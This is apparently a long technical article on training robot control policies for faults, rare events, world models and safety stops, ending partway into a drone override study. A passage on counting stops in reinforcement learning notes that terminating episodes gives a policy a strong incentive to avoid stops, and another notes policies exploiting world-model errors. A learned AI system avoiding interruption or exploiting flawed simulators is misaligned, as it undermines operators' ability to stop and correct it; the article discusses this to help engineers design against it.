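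The real robot, a 12 kg Unitree A1, completed every trial on sand, mud and tall vegetation. It also completed 80% of trials across a pile of pebbles and 70% of trials down steps on a hiking trail, although its training included no stairs or sinking ground. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. It could carry 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate. When Kumar and colleagues switched off the adaptation module, the robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forward.

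### Adding a map of the ground

A robot without cameras has to hit a step before it can react to it. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal's student a height map built from depth sensors. Such maps are often wrong, because snow interferes with the sensors and tall grass looks like solid ground, so the team corrupted the map during training. In 60% of episodes the map had ordinary errors, in 30% it had large offsets, and in 10% it had so much noise that it was useless. The student learned a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the information from the map, which let it rely less on the map when the map did not match the feel of the ground.

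The robot completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to the 76 minutes that a hiking planner suggests for people. It stopped only for a battery change and a detached shoe. In controlled tests, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the 2020 controller often got stuck at 20 cm. Its top speed on flat ground was 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as with the 2020 controller. With its depth sensors covered, it still climbed two stairs after bumping into the first one.

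### What newer systems have changed

Many recent projects use privileged information without a separate teacher. They give it to the critic, which exists only during training, and train the policy at the same time on ordinary sensor readings. Guanya Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* includes the example of *FALCON*, a humanoid policy. Its critic receives the body's true velocity and the force on the hands, while the policy gets the current readings and those from four earlier steps. *SleepWalking* (2026) gives two reasons for avoiding a separate teacher: it adds a training stage, and it may limit the student to information and behaviours that the teacher represents.

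Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a 68 kg four-legged robot, Kyon, in one stage but kept the idea of matching a summary. Their critic compresses the privileged facts, including which joints work, into a summary r. The policy makes its own summary r̂ from recent sensor readings, and the training error includes the difference:

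$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{r}_t - r_t\rVert^2$$

With both this term and a memory, the policy earned more reward than with only one of them.

Other systems extend RMA. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) keeps RMA-style modules to estimate friction and bounciness for a Unitree Go2 robot with an arm on its back, and adds a separate network that estimates which leg joint is faulty. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) drops privileged labels. Its network learns about an arm's condition by predicting how far each joint and the hand will move, then comparing the prediction with the actual movement.

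### Practising with broken joints

Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength only between 90% and 110% of normal, so a dead or locked joint was well outside the range their policy trained on. *Generalized Locomotion in Out-of-distribution Conditions with Robust Transformer* (2025) tested leg faults that differed from those in training, and a robot controlled by an RMA policy quickly fell in two of three cases.

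To train a policy to handle joint failures, Gravina and colleagues picked a random joint and a random moment in each episode, then multiplied the joint's torque by 0.25 until the episode ended. They lowered this factor towards zero as the policy improved. After a knee failure, the robot often switched to walking on three legs. After a hip failure, it could still use the damaged leg for balance. Giving the policy one earlier sensor reading provided most of the benefit of memory, probably because a dead motor stops following commands at once. The physical Kyon robot kept walking after a rear knee lost power, but only in a demonstration on flat ground.

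Training with faults helps a policy more when the policy can also estimate which joints have weakened. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) weakened up to eight joints of a simulated Go2 robot. On flat ground, a policy trained without faults earned an average return of 12.4, and one trained with faults earned 18.2. Adding a network that estimated each joint's remaining strength from the last ten timesteps raised the return to 36.1.

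Khoshnazar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether practice with one fault prepares a robot for others. They started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They left it unchanged and trained a small second policy to correct its commands. In some training episodes, one of four joints on a simulated Franka arm was locked throughout. In the main tests, the fault was in a joint that had always worked during training.

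The small policy uses the same network to read the recent commands and movements of each joint in turn, so it can recognise a pattern from one joint in another. A comparison policy of equal size used one network for all the joints together. The table gives success rates across 28 tasks:

| Condition | No correction | One network for all joints | Same network for each joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy arm | 91.4% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
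| Trained joint locked | 41.6% | 73.8% | 86.7% |
| **Untrained joint:** locked throughout | 24.8% | 41.9% | 59.3% |
| Locks partway through | 50.4% | 61.5% | 72.4% |
| Extra damping | 45.8% | 55.6% | 67.8% |
| Extra friction | 40.6% | 51.8% | 64.2% |
| Weakened motor | 44.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| Reduced range of movement | 32.7% | 54.7% | 48.2% |

Both policies improved on the uncorrected model under every fault, but the one that read each joint separately did no better than the other with weak motors or reduced ranges. Khoshnazar and colleagues explain that damping and friction suppress motion much as a lock does, whereas a joint with a weak motor still moves partway, and a joint with a reduced range behaves normally until it reaches the limit. Training with locked joints therefore transfers better to a stiff joint than to a weak one. Removing the history reduced success with the untrained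 joint locked from 59.3% to 39.4%.

On a real arm, the policy succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, against 13 for the comparison policy. With the untrained joint locked, it succeeded in 7 of 10. However, the team imitated the lock in software by commanding the joint to hold its angle, which avoided triggering the arm's safety reflex. A joint that jams mechanically could trigger that reflex and stop the arm before the policy can adapt.

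Zhong and colleagues tested leg faults on hardware. Their robot picked an object off the ground and placed it on tables of three heights, with 20 trials per height for each kind of fault:

| Fault | Robot stayed up | Object placed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened joint | 59 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Joint without torque | 55 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Locked joint, absent from training | 50 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

Lack of practice may not be the only reason for the lower score with locked joints. In the examples the team describes, the locked joint was a calf joint and the weakened one was a hip joint, and calf faults caused more falls than hip faults in simulation.

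Training a policy with motor faults does not necessarily make it worse at controlling a healthy robot. In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), policies trained with weakened motors survived every test on a healthy robot, while policies trained only on healthy robots survived 57% to 70% of tests with weakened motors.

### When the inference fails

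A student cannot infer anything that doesn't affect its sensor readings. Lee and colleagues write that their robot would walk off a cliff if commanded to. The robot with the height map can't sense the ground behind an edge. Miki and colleagues warn that its policy acts as if the surface continues, so the robot may step off and fall. A damaged motor, like a weak battery, may have no effect on ordinary walking and become detectable only when the robot jumps.

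When a student policy lacks information that its teacher has, training it to copy the teacher can work worse than training it by reward. Suppose a corridor has a hole that is equally likely to cover the left two-thirds or the right two-thirds of the floor. The teacher is given the hole's position and steers to the safe side, with an action of −1 for left or +1 for right. The student can't detect the hole, so it learns the action with the smallest average squared error, which is 0. It walks straight ahead and falls in every time. A policy trained by reward could choose one side and survive half the time.

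A teacher also never needs to test for conditions it has already been given. The wheeled robot in the earlier example brakes before a corner to test the grip, but a teacher that already has the friction value would not brake, so its student would not learn to either. Engineers who want a policy to test a possibly faulty knee before putting weight on it need to train the policy by reward, without giving it the knee's actual condition.

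Even when the readings contain enough information to identify a fault, the robot may be falling before the network has inferred it. Suppose a knee fails just after RMA's adaptation module has updated. For the next tenth of a second, the base policy uses a summary computed before the failure. At the next update, only 10 of the 50 remembered steps show the fault. An unsupported body falls 5 cm in a tenth of a second and 44 cm in three-tenths. A robot with three good legs has more time than this, but a humanoid whose only supporting knee gives way may not. The base policy still reacts to the body's tilt 100 times a second, but with an inaccurate estimate of what the legs can do.

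A faster estimator helps a policy adapt when conditions change. Zhong and colleagues' network identified the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds, using only the last few readings. Training with sudden changes also helps. Kumar and colleagues drew new simulated conditions about every 2.5 seconds on average, instead of only at a reset. A longer memory slows adaptation once conditions improve. When Lee and colleagues decoded their student's estimate of friction, it dropped as soon as a foot slipped on a wet whiteboard, but rose again only about two seconds after the robot had returned to normal ground. The student's memory was two seconds long, so the slip probably had to pass out of it first.

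The network can also treat an unfamiliar event as a familiar one, because it isn't trained to output that none of the known conditions fits. This is sometimes useful. Lee and colleagues' training included outside forces but no plants. In dense vegetation, the decoded estimate showed a force pushing against the robot, and the policy responded by pushing through. But if a person held the robot back, the sensor readings could be much the same, and the robot would push against the person.

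Lost foot contact is a more dangerous case. In training, the feet may have lost contact mainly when the robot slipped, stumbled or fell. If someone picks up the robot and tilts it, the contact and tilt readings resemble those of a fall, so the policy may swing the legs to recover balance that the robot hasn't lost, much as the humanoid hanging from a rope did. Adding lifts to the training lets the network learn to handle them separately, as long as something in the readings distinguishes a lift from a fall. Takeovers also need to be included in training, because they fill the policy's memory with movements it did not command.

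## Adding rare events from failures, logs, search and learned models

Engineers who add an event such as a lift to training have to choose how often it happens and find realistic examples of it. Copying its real frequency rarely works, because most of these events are too rare for the policy to learn from.

### Seven hundred events in a billion steps

Suppose someone lifts a robot once every eight hours of operation. At 50 steps a second, eight hours is 1.44 million steps, so a billion simulated steps at the natural rate contain about 700 lifts. An event that happens once every 2,000 hours would appear about three times. PPO makes the shortage worse because it discards each batch of experience after using it. With batches of 100,000 steps, a lift appears in about one batch in 14, and training on the ordinary walking in between can undo what the policy learned from it.

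The usual remedy is oversampling, which means simulating an event more often than it happens in reality. If each episode lasts 20 seconds (1,000 steps) and engineers add a lift to one episode in ten, a billion steps contain 100,000 lifts.

Oversampling a rare event does little harm to the policy's behaviour once the sensor readings make the event obvious. The best response to being lifted into the air is the same whether people lift the robot every day or once a year. But oversampling can make the policy too cautious before the event. For example, an arm carrying a tray might earn a reward of 10 for moving fast, or −90 if somebody bumps it, and 9 for moving slowly whether or not it is bumped. Moving fast is better as long as bumps happen in fewer than 1% of episodes. At a natural rate of one episode in 1,440, moving fast earns 9.93 on average. If the simulator adds a bump to every tenth episode,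 moving fast earns 0 on average, so the policy learns to move slowly. Engineers may want that caution if a bump could scald someone, but then they should set the penalty to reflect the injury instead of relying on the sampling rate.

Ambiguous readings cause a different error. Suppose a certain pattern of tilt and foot contact is 50 times as likely in an episode with a lift as in one without. If a tenth of training episodes contain a lift, 85% of the training episodes with that pattern do. In the real building, where one episode in 1,440 contains a lift, only about 3% of the episodes with the pattern do. A policy that has learned to relax the robot's legs when the robot is probably in the air would then relax them during an ordinary stumble. Engineers can reduce this error by making lifts rarer towards the end of training, or by giving episodes with lifts less weight when they update the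 policy.

Oversampling also distorts the failure rate measured in simulation, but importance weights can correct it. If an event has probability p per episode in reality and q in the simulator, the corrected estimate from N episodes is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if the event occurred} \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

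where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Say engineers run 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 of them with a lift. The robot falls in 300 of the episodes with a lift and in 9 of the others. The raw failure rate is 3.1%. With p = 1/1,440 and q = 1/10, each fall during a lift counts as 0.007 of a failure and each other fall as 1.11, so the corrected rate is 0.12%. At the natural rate, the same 10,000 episodes would have contained about seven lifts, too few to show that the robot falls in 30% of them.

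The correction is only as accurate as p. If people lift the robot ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true failure rate is 0.31%. Weighting also cannot correct for events that the simulator never produces.

### Where to get the events

Engineers can write simple events by hand, but many rare events depend on details that nobody would think to write down. Four other sources can supply them:

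| Source | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A real failure, rebuilt with variations | The robot has failed and the simulator can reproduce the failure | Covers only failures that have already happened |
| Recorded logs, replayed with changes | The logs contain near misses, or disturbances that are hard to model | Recorded people and vehicles don't react to the changes |
| A search for failures | The simulator is accurate and engineers don't know the policy's weak points | Can find flaws in the simulator instead of flaws in the policy |
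| A learned world model | The event is mainly visual, and varied video of it exists | May produce events that look right but break the laws of physics |

### One failure, twenty variations

*Fail2Progress*, which repeats a failed action in simulation to find out whether the simulator or the robot's own predictions were wrong, can also generate training data from the failure. A single example is too little to retrain a large network, so Huang and colleagues build 20 variations of it:

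1. The robot records the scene before the failure, the skill it used and the relations between the objects, such as which ones were inside a box.
2. An algorithm generates 20 scenes with the same relations but different object positions. It adjusts all 20 together and pushes similar ones apart, a method called Stein variational inference.
3. For each scene, the algorithm picks an action whose outcome the robot's model is unsure about.
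4. The simulator builds the scenes out of simple shapes, such as blocks and open boxes, and runs the actions.
5. The team trains the robot's model further on the results.

The team tested this on a simulated task in which the robot organises objects on a table, with 300 trials for each method:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained on 40,000 examples | 11% |
| 20 more examples of the ordinary kind | 13% |
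| 2,000 more examples of the ordinary kind | 16% |
| Original model, but making a new plan after each failure | 24% |
| 20 variations of the failure, each optimised separately | 45% |
| 20 variations of the failure, optimised together | 86% |

Twenty relevant examples therefore helped far more than 2,000 ordinary ones. The real robot succeeded in about 80% of trials, with ten trials for each number of objects. In another simulated task, where the robot moved several objects at once, success fell from 87% with three objects to 71% with seven, a number not used in training.

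The retrained network predicts the results of skills such as pushing and placing, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 variations would be enough for a reinforcement learning policy that controls every joint. The method also doesn't learn from failures that the simulator can't reproduce. To cover a bumped table, for example, an engineer would have to add the bump to the simulator before varying its force and timing.

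### Replaying logs with changes

Some disturbances are easier to record than to model. Late network packets, for example, tend to come in bursts. If a simulator draws each delay independently, long bursts almost never occur. Engineers can instead record the delays on a busy network and replay the recording at different points in the robot's stride, which preserves the bursts.

Replaying other people's movements is harder, because a recorded pedestrian keeps walking no matter what the robot does. Scenes reconstructed from recordings also break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, according to Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company. Learned models can fill in the missing views. In NVIDIA's example, its OmniDreams model shows a right turn at a junction where the recorded car drove straight on.

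Logs also leave out the worst outcomes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, so nearly every dangerous moment in the data ends safely. Robot logs have the same bias if an operator catches the robot whenever it starts to fall.

One way to restore the missing outcomes is to edit the log. STRIVE, a 2022 method, changes the recorded path of another road user so that it conflicts with the car's path, then looks for a path the car could have taken to avoid the conflict. The second step matters because a policy learns nothing useful from a crash that no action could have prevented.

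### Searching for failures

A search needs no recorded failure. In adaptive stress testing, which researchers applied in 2015 to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, an algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulator and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the system fails}$$

Here x is the disturbance at each step, such as a push or a sensor error, and p(x) is its probability. Without the probabilities, the search would choose the strongest push available. For example, a 200-newton push with a probability of one in a million might knock over a walking robot. Two 50-newton pushes half a second apart might also knock it over, because the second arrives while the robot is still on one leg. If each of these pushes has a probability of one in a hundred, the pair has a probability of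 one in ten thousand. The search selects the pair, which is 100 times as likely as the single push and much more informative about the policy.

The search can use reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the tested system fail. But failures are rare, so it learns nothing from most of its experience. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues addressed this in 2023 in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by removing the uneventful moments from the training data and connecting the dangerous ones. This let the simulated drivers around the tested car learn when a risky manoeuvre would matter. The team then used importance weights to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic from the resulting crashes. They reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing at natural rates. They also tested a real car on a track, with simulated vehicles around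 it.

A search can vary only what engineers let it vary. If the simulator has no emergency stop, the search will never reveal that the policy handles one badly. Searches are also good at finding simulator bugs, such as a foot that sinks through the floor when two pushes coincide, so engineers should replay each failure in a second simulator, or gently on the robot, before training on it.

### World models in 2026

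A world model is a neural network that predicts what the sensors will show next, usually as video, given the current readings and a chosen action. The network learns from recordings how scenes change, so engineers don't have to program each event.

Driving companies have taken this furthest. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive scenes, and adapted it to produce both camera images and lidar, the laser readings its cars use to measure distance. Genie 3 learned from a very large video collection, so the adapted model can generate things Waymo's cars have never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, place other road users, set the traffic lights, or replay a recorded drive with a different decision by the car. Waymo's announcement includes examples but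 no measurements of how accurately the model predicts what happens next.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured this for two other models, Vista and GEM. The team took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave each model the image from half a second before impact, along with the path the car took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. When there was no collision, it was most often because the generated car left the path it had been given, or because the vehicles moved at matching speeds and the gap never closed. In one case, a van disappeared from the scene Vista generated.

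The team then trained a model on ordinary driving plus 6,194 clips of real crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. It generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also wrongly generated a collision for 8% of crash-free clips from the same video collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM.

This difference affects which action each model favours. The team tested this using recordings from six trials in which they drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model favoured braking at all 30 moments tested, and Vista at nine. Before the dummy moved, the new model favoured braking unnecessarily at three of 30 moments, and Vista at none.

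World models for robot arms have a similar bias towards success. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two of them overestimated how often policies succeed, especially weaker ones, which made good and bad policies look more alike. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a standard model tended to show a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training reduced the average error in its predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Results are better under familiar conditions. *GeniWorld* (2026) reported a strong correlation between predicted and real success on four tasks, including folding a towel and opening a drawer.

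*WorldFailBench* (2026) argues that a world model can match how often a policy fails without reproducing how it fails or under what conditions. Training on failures requires a model that gets all three right. If the real robot drops cups because they slip, but the robot in the world model drops them because it misses the handle, practice in the model will improve the wrong movement.

### Whether generated crashes obey physics

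Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, tested eight video models on vehicle collisions. They reconstructed the vehicles' movements from each generated video and checked whether total momentum stayed the same through the impact, as it nearly does in a real crash:

$$J_p = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\sum_i m_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

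Here p is the total momentum of the vehicles, and m and v are each vehicle's mass and speed before impact. If a car hits an identical parked car, the score is 0 if both roll on at half the moving car's original speed and 1 if both stop immediately.

The models scored between 0.68 and 0.96, while the reference videos scored 0.31. Smooth, sharp videos could still get the physics wrong. In a clip from Google's Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stopped at impact and then sped up again with no apparent cause. Training one model further on crash data improved its score from 0.89 to 0.65, which was still about twice the reference score.

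The models are clearly worse than the reference, but these scores leave the size of the difference uncertain. A video automatically scores 1 if the vehicles never touch, so a high average mixes missing crashes with impossible ones. Vehicles can't gain energy from a real collision, yet the reference videos scored 0.25 for energy gain, so part of every score is measurement error. The momentum formula also can't detect one vehicle passing through another, because neither changes speed.

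Contact is a weak point for robot world models too. *RoboWorld* (2026) lists objects in contact as a key limitation of its model, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors. For instance, if a generated cup sticks to the fingers without a firm grip, the policy can succeed in training without learning to grip firmly.

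For now, world models are better suited to teaching a robot to recognise a rare event than to teaching it how to move during one. They can show a child running towards a delivery robot in many lighting conditions. For a fall, a jammed joint or a lift, engineers need forces and joint angles, which physics simulators provide but video doesn't. A world model trained on recordings without emergency stops is also likely to show a robot arm still moving after somebody presses the stop button, just as Vista showed cars avoiding crashes.

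### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from the company that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. The company wrote that the confirmation rule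 dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Its first remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

A simulation of one car at one dark signal would probably have missed this. The car stops, asks for help, gets an answer after a few seconds and drives on, so the test counts as a success. The problem appears only when many cars share the same staff. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or staff, so these figures are invented. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, four requests arrive each minute and nobody waits. In a power cut, 60 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

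In a real queue, a robotaxi waiting for help can also lead to more requests, because any car it blocks may send its own. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Engineers can use Waymo's new world model to switch off a traffic light, but the model wouldn't reveal the queue by itself because it generates what one car's sensors detect, and the queue is in an office. To find the problem, engineers need to simulate the whole fleet. A few dozen lines of code with arrival times, answering times and a number of staff would reproduce the backlog above without physics or images. Engineers also need to make the failures happen together. If each traffic light fails independently, hundreds will almost never be dark at once,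 just as 12 independently drawn motors almost never weaken together.

The fleet simulation can then improve the training of a single car or robot. If the simulator always answers a request within five seconds, the policy may learn to wait wherever it is. Training with waiting times drawn from a simulated power cut may teach it to pull over before asking. The same applies to warehouse robots that share one operator or wireless network.

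In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, urged regulators to look beyond power cuts and called for proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and bring down the phone network at the same time, so passing a power-cut test would not be enough.

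### The dispute over real and simulated data

Some researchers think that robots should learn about such events mainly from real experience. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for this in a 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*. He compares substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation and videos of people, to a spork, which does the work of a spoon and a fork but neither very well. He argues that a substitute helps only where behaviour that works in it also works in reality, and where the model can't distinguish the two. Better models distinguish them more easily, so they learn less about reality from the substitute. Hiding the differences from the model also hides information it could have used. He accepts substitute data as a supplement to real data.

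In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Levine added that experience a system generates for itself "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". The system can use that experience to rehearse and compare alternatives, but information about the world has to come from outside. He expects simulation to become more useful once a model has learned enough from real data to recognise which parts of the simulation matter.

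One reader of the essay objected that tennis players build most of their skill through drills before they face strong opponents, and asked how much real data a robot needs. Another suggested that enough domain randomisation could reduce the bias that engineers build into a simulator. Levine replied that those who found his argument obvious were split about evenly between thinking it obviously right and obviously wrong.

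The main counterargument is that nobody can collect enough dangerous events. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* says that many can't be collected deliberately at scale without unacceptable risk. Ye and colleagues note that even safe data is expensive, since every hour of it needs a robot, an operator and somebody to reset the scene. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, takes a middle position. It finds simulation most successful for the first stage of training, before moving to more specific data, and says that simulators still model flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts poorly.

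The strength of each argument depends on how often the event happens and how much harm it does. If an event happens once every eight hours of operation, a fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would record it about 1,000 times a day. Levine's approach is practical for such events, and the recordings will include details that no engineer would have thought of. An event that happens once in 100,000 robot-hours would appear about every 12 days, so a year of data would hold only about 30 examples. If the event injures someone, it would be wrong to collect even one example on purpose.

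The experiments support using a little real data to direct a lot of simulation. *Fail2Progress* turned one real failure into 20 useful variations. The driving model learned to predict crashes only after the team added videos of real ones. This supports Levine's point about information, but nobody had to stage crashes for the videos because they showed ones that had already happened.

Engineers need even less recorded experience to simulate events that people designed. For example, the Franka arm's rule for stopping after missed commands is published, so engineers can simulate the stop thousands of times before it happens on the real arm.

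## Putting stops and takeovers into the training environment

Besides knowing the rule for a stop, engineers who want to simulate it first need to find out what the motors do, because some stops cut the power and others leave it on. Then they have to decide how the learning algorithm counts the lost time and what information the policy has about the interruption when it gets control back.

### Stop categories

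IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains them for the company's arms. The last column below lists the equivalent simulator settings for each category.

| Category | Power to the motors | Movement | In the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Uncontrolled | Set motor torque to zero and close the brakes after a measured delay |
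| 1 | Cut once the robot stands still | Controlled slowdown | Slow the joints down, then close the brakes |
| 2 | Kept on | Controlled slowdown, then a held position | Slow the joints down, then hold their angles |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its path. In a category 1 stop, the arm slows down along its programmed path. A learned policy has no such path because it sends one target at a time, so engineers have to test what the safety controller does with the last target it received.

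A motor without a brake keeps turning for a while after it loses power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the drive as coasting to a stop unless an outside force keeps it moving. Gravity is such a force, so a raised arm without brakes falls when it loses power.

Stops with the same name can belong to different categories. The emergency stop button triggers a category 1 stop on Universal Robots' arms, while ABB's manual for its IRB 2600 arm lists category 0 as the default. Universal Robots also uses "protective stop" in two ways. In its FAQ, the term means a category 2 stop, typically after a light curtain or scanner detects a person, and in its glossary it means a category 0 stop after the arm exceeds a safety limit. An engineer who finds "protective stop" in a log has to check whether the motors kept their power.

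The way a robot restarts also varies. After a light-curtain stop, a Universal Robots arm can resume by itself or wait for a manual reset, depending on how it is set up. After an emergency stop on the ABB arm, someone has to reset the button and then press another one to switch the motors on. According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of ISO's standard for industrial robots requires a safety-rated interlock for starting and restarting. A simulated policy should therefore have no action that ends a stop.

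### Why a balancing robot falls

An arm bolted to a table can hold its position on brakes alone. A humanoid stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance. Take an invented humanoid whose centre of mass is h = 0.9 metres above its ankles. If the ankles lose power while the robot stands still with a small lean θ₀, and all its other joints stay rigid, the lean grows as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\big(t\sqrt{g/h}\big)$$

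A lean of 1 degree grows to 2.7 degrees after half a second and 20 degrees after 1.1 seconds. A robot whose knees also lose power falls sooner, because they fold. Brakes on every joint would hold the robot in a fixed pose, but it would stay up only if its weight were above its feet, which is often not the case in mid-stride.

Agility Robotics added an external safety controller for Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop, which also covers lost communication. This stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

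Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, also reacts to people before anyone presses a button. Its maker says it can respond by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", as quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (2026). Sitting helps because the robot then has less far to fall if the power goes off. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and legged humanoids are still less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels.

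For training purposes, a humanoid's category 1 stop is a short takeover followed by a loss of power. Another controller has to bring the robot to a stable pose, as Sun and colleagues' fallback controller does, so the simulator needs a copy of that controller.

ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, isn't finished. It should fill a gap in the existing standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the ISO standards for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. The new standard applies to robots that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power", but it doesn't cover their use in homes or places open to the public.

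ISO had a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 a committee was reviewing the next version. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reported that the ISO standard was expected to be finished within four years. Until it is, engineers training a humanoid have to get the details of its stop from the manufacturer.

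### How the algorithm counts a stop

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and after each step there is a 1% chance that somebody stops it. The value V of the robot's normal working state depends on how the training code treats the stop.

Termination treats it as a true end. No reward follows, so only the 99% of cases without a stop contribute to the future:

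$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{1-0.9801} \approx 50$$

Truncation also cuts the episode, but the algorithm then adds the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed without the stop. The 1% disappears from the calculation:

$$V = 1 + 0.99\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = 100$$

In a pause, the robot earns nothing for 20 steps and then carries on:

$$V = 1 + 0.99\,\big(0.99\,V + 0.01 \times 0.99^{20}\,V\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \approx 85$$

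The remaining option is to replace the action. The episode continues, but another controller moves the robot for 20 steps. If that controller earns half the normal reward, the value is about 92.

| Treatment | Value | Cost of one stop | What the policy practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 50 | 50 | Nothing after the stop |
| Truncation | 100 | 0 | Nothing after the stop |
| 20-step pause | 85 | 15 | Restarting from where the robot stopped |
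| 20-step replacement | 92 | 8 | Continuing from where the other controller left the robot |

Terminating the episode is appropriate when a stop ends the job, for example because the robot has broken something. If the episode also terminates when a technician pauses the robot to go to lunch, the critic learns too low a value for the state the robot was in, and the policy has a strong incentive to avoid stops.

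Truncation makes sense when the stop has nothing to do with the robot's behaviour and engineers don't need to train the policy on the restart. It is a poor choice for a stop that prevented an accident. If somebody pressed the button because the arm was about to hit a shelf, the critic may value that state as if the arm would have carried on working, and the policy isn't penalised for bringing the arm so close. Training code that uses a single "done" signal for both truncation and termination treats every truncation as a termination.

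Only a pause or a replacement lets the policy practise what comes afterwards. The length of the pause matters. At 50 steps a second, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds. A six-second pause adds 300 empty steps, after which discounting leaves hardly any weight on later rewards, so the value falls to about 52, almost the same as termination. The policy still learns from the steps after the restart, since the algorithm computes a return for each of them. But the critic assigns the moments before a long pause almost the same value as if the robot were about to shut down for good. Engineers can avoid this by stopping the discounting during the pause, which brings the value back to 100.

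A pause should stop the policy while the simulator keeps running the physics, with the motor torques appropriate to the stop category. Freezing the whole simulation is easy, but a cup slipping from the gripper will then hang in the air until the restart. In reality the cup falls, and the conveyor belt may keep moving.

### A drone that gets its controls back

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, Cranfield University, 2026) uses a simplified drone simulation to study what happens after a takeover. The drone flies at a constant 1.5 metres per second across a flat area of 20 by 20 metres, and the policy chooses only how sharply to turn, ten times a second. The drone has to reach a destination without hitting any of ten other aircraft, which change direction at random.

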